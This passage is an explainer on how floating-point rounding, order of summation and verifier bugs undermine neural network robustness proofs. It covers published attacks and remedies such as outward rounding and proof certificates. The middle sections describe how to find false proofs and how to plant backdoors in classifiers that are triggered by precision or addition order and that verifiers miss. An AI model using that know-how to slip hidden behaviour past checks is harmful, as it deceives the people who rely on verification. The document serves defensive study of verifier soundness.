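- The verifier reads a file, but the deployed program may carry out the file's calculations in a different order or at a different precision.

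### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most non-integer values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2^53 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2^53 therefore gives 2^53 again, and the order of a sum can change its result:

- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

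The result also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit and 1 in 64-bit.

A neuron may add up thousands of terms. Different processors and software libraries add them in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on two machines. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the answer when two classes are almost tied.

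### Inputs that break a verified network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to find false proofs. They trained one small classifier on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs. They then used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to check robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for digits and 2/255 for photographs.

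The attack starts from an image that MIPVerify has proven robust and has three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust, so that lowering the brightness factor by another 10^-7 or less would change the verdict.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an image in the box where the correct class has almost its smallest lead.
3. Change that image's pixels at random by up to 2 × 10^-7, staying inside the box and keeping the changes that reduce the lead when the network actually runs.

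If the lead becomes negative, the image is a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify reported as proven. Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images per dataset, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions (layers that apply the same small set of weights across the whole image).

| How the network ran | Digits broken, of 32 | Photographs broken, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
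| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It worked most often with the Winograd method, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

The 82 successes show that someone who controls only the input can find false proofs about an ordinarily trained network. They don't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong, because the attack moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove.

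Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a safety margin does not solve the problem, because a network's weights can magnify a rounding error by any amount. An example of such a margin is proving robustness for changes of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999.

They demonstrated this on CROWN, whose loose bounds had protected it from the first attack because it proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. They therefore built a network in which the largest possible input to the last ReLU neuron is exactly zero. The neuron's output should always be 0, and the network chooses the class by comparing that output with 10^-7.

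CROWN merges the earlier layers into a single linear formula and proves that the class never changes. The running network computes those layers one at a time and rounds at each step. For some inputs, this rounding pushes the neuron's output above 10^-7. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for all five ways of running the network. Multiplying the outputs by 10^7 would make the scores look ordinary, and this multiplication could be split across several layers so that no single weight stands out.

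### Sound bounds that miss the deployed output

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this does not guarantee that a "proven" verdict holds for the deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce.

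Suppose a neuron adds 1, 1, 2^53 and −2^53, whose exact total is 2. A careful verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which is called outward rounding, so that its bounds contain the exact total.

| Order of addition | Result in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic | Bounds with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + ω − ω | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| ω + 1 + 1 − ω | 0 | 0 to 4 |

A verifier that adds in the first order gets a correct bound on the exact value. If the deployed program adds in the second order, it outputs 0, which is outside that bound. Calculating the bound in exact arithmetic would not help, because the exact total is 2.

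Szász and colleagues used sums like this to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. In most settings, the sum has its expected value and the classifier is 98.11% accurate. When the precision or the order of addition changes the sum, the network switches to wrong answers and its accuracy falls to 0.11%.

They ran the order-based backdoors in eight settings, covering every combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (1 or 10 images). They also tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly, in ten configurations on 100 images each.

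| What triggers the backdoor | Settings in which it was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, by design | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Even the batch size could activate a backdoor. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network whose backdoor was easiest to activate was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten.

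The hardest backdoor remains a theoretical threat, since none of the eight settings activated it. The precision backdoor is more practical because it only requires the network to be deployed at a different precision from the verifier's. All of these attacks require someone to tamper with the weights, so they matter most to people who verify networks supplied by others. But Szász and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which changing only the order of operations produced misclassified inputs.

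### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The same problem arose at the 2025 verification competition without an attacker. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the machine used to check them.

The organisers therefore published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counts only if it breaks the property when they run it. In the other, the output may miss the required condition by up to 10^-6. The table shows how many verdicts counted as incorrect under each rule.

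| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

A more lenient rule produces more incorrect verdicts because each newly accepted counterexample contradicts every "proven" verdict on that property. The totals confirm this, since accepted proofs fell by 433, incorrect verdicts rose by the same number, and accepted refutations did not change for any tool.

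SobolBox, whose "unsat" verdicts are not proofs, accounts for 382 of the 433. The other 51 are not necessarily false proofs. In the small network from earlier, the property y ≤ 2 is true, and a real counterexample would need y > 2. With a tolerance of 10^-6, the point (1, 0), where y = 2, would still count as a counterexample, and a verifier that had correctly proven the property would lose points.

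The counts also include refutations with a missing or invalid counterexample. A tool can correctly report that a property is false but fail to supply an input that the organisers accept. In the clearest case, a new tool called Agate had 955 incorrect results in 2026. Its developer told Ladner and colleagues that a last-minute bug had made its counterexamples invalid, so many of the 955 were probably failed refutations.

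The rules changed in 2026 to prevent a tolerance from turning a true property into a false one. A counterexample's input must now meet the original limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by at most 10^-4, the tool avoids a penalty, but its counterexample can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed environment makes the results repeatable, but a borderline counterexample may still fail on other hardware.

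### Bugs in the verifier's code

A verifier's errors can also be much larger than rounding errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every property in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch errors like this. They trained networks to misclassify a known input that attacks have difficulty finding. That input is a counterexample to the property being checked, so a verifier that reports the property as proven must be wrong, even if no other tool can refute it. The original benchmark mixes 206 properties that have planted counterexamples with 260 that don't, so that developers can't assume every property is false. In the 2025 competition's version, every property has a counterexample.

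The planted counterexamples lie very close to the boundary between classes. In two of the networks, their average distance from it was less than 0.001, in boxes that allowed changes of 0.2 and 0.5. A verifier can avoid an error by answering "unknown", as happened in most cases.

SoundnessBench exposed false proofs from three verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Their shared library, auto_LiRPA, computed bounds as if each window started where the previous one ended, and gave no warning when this was wrong. For the values a, b, c and d and windows of two, it would average only (a, b) and (c, d), even if the windows moved by one value at a time and the real layer also averaged (b, c).

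One of these networks had nine properties with planted counterexamples, so all nine were false. Both verifiers reported all nine as proven when splitting on neurons. When splitting on inputs, α,β-CROWN reported six as proven and NeuralSAT reported three. The auto_LiRPA developers have since fixed the bug, and both verifiers use the corrected version.

This bug also shows why agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use different search methods, but they made the same mistake because they relied on the same code.

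The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 10 on a network with tanh activations and 19 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi but have not found the cause. The benchmark exposed no errors in PyRAT or in Marabou's 2024 version, though neither supported the vision transformers. A clean result is also limited evidence because the networks tested have at most 75 inputs.

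The competition can't rule out bugs either, because it usually accepts a proof if no other tool supplies a valid counterexample. In 2026, vibecheck came second with 1,947 accepted proofs. Its team built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and describes it as "vibe-coded". Its high score is evidence that it works well, but nobody has independently checked each proof.

### Remedies for rounding errors

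Outward rounding is the most direct way to account for rounding in the verifier's own calculations. PyRAT uses sound floating-point bounds, and mixed-integer solvers can do something similar. The main drawback is that outward rounding widens the bounds and slows the calculations. It can also be hard to combine with fast GPU code, and PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for the CPU version.

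As the sum with ω showed, outward rounding covers the deployed network only if the verifier also follows the deployed calculation. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Changing the batch size, updating a library or moving to another GPU could therefore invalidate a "proven" verdict.

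If the order of additions can vary from run to run, the verifier has to cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results is NP-hard. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find them.

A looser bound is easier to calculate. If a computer adds n numbers in any order and rounds each result to the nearest available value, the total error is at most

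(n − 1) × u × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values),

where u is 2^-24 for 32-bit numbers and 2^-53 for 64-bit numbers. A sum of 1,000 terms, each between −1 and 1, could therefore be wrong by at most about 0.06 in 32-bit arithmetic. The actual error is usually far smaller, so adding this allowance at every neuron could make the final bounds too loose to prove anything. Methods such as Winograd convolution don't simply reorder the sum, so they need a separate analysis.

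Exact rational arithmetic removes rounding from the verifier by storing numbers as fractions. The earlier proof about a quotation-mark circuit used this method. Jia and Rinard expect it to be too slow for larger networks. Every step that prepares the problem for the solver, including computing the bounds on hidden neurons, must also be exact. Even then, the result applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard found no deep learning library that supports this.

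Integer networks avoid the mismatch because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers don't become too large to store. Networks on floating-point hardware can get the same benefit by restricting weights and activations to evenly spaced values. For example, if both are multiples of 1/16, their products and the sums of those products are multiples of 1/256. If the hardware's total error in each sum is always less than 1/512, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer.

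The verifier and the deployed network can then compute exactly the same function. However, training is more constrained, which can reduce accuracy, as with the binary traffic-sign classifiers described earlier. Szász and colleagues also consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising way to achieve practically sound verification, because its rounding error has a known limit.

### Proofs that another program can check

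Changing the arithmetic doesn't protect against bugs in the verifier. A verifier is usually too complex to prove correct, so some researchers have it produce a proof certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, researchers then need to verify only the checker.

For the small network and the property y ≤ 2.5, a certificate could list the four cases and show how to combine the input limits in each one.

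| Case | Formula for y | Input limits to add | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 on | 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| Only h1 on | x1 + x2 | (x1 ≤ 1) + (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| Only h2 on | x1 − x2 | (x1 ≤ 1) + (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| Both off | 0 | None | y = 0 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each combination contradicts y > 2.5. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

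*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. The checker goes through the tree of cases and computes linear combinations without division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding. If a rounding error made Marabou return a false "unsat", the check fails at the affected case and the user gets a warning.

The original checker was written in C++ and could itself have rounding errors or bugs. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Users can make it faster by using unverified data structures or by accepting parts of a certificate unchecked, but either makes the result less reliable. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) gives formal guarantees for the implementation, including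 a proof of the mathematics behind its use of the Farkas lemma.

Certificates can be very large, because a verifier may record many intermediate facts that the final proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing these facts. On average, the best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%.

Producing certificates also slows the verifier down, because it must turn off any optimization that the certificate format can't record. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) aims to support certificates for one such optimization, proving the property on a simplified network. The certificate must then show that the result also holds for the original network. The paper describes this as work in progress.

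Competition tools don't yet have to supply certificates. Kaulen and colleagues describe certificates as a longer-term goal and cite recent research on proof generation, including work by NeuralSAT's developers. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing certificate methods work only with particular verifiers, whereas SoundnessBench can test any verifier that supports its networks.

A certificate also proves a result only about the constraints it starts from. If a verifier parses an average-pooling layer incorrectly and passes the resulting constraints to the checker, the checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong network. To catch that mistake, the checker would have to build the constraints itself from the network file.

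Even a certificate that passes a checker describes the network in the file, evaluated in exact arithmetic, and may not hold for the deployed program. For example, a checker would accept a proof that 1 + 1 + ω − ω equals 2, but the deployed program could still return 0 if ω is so large that floating-point rounding loses the 2.
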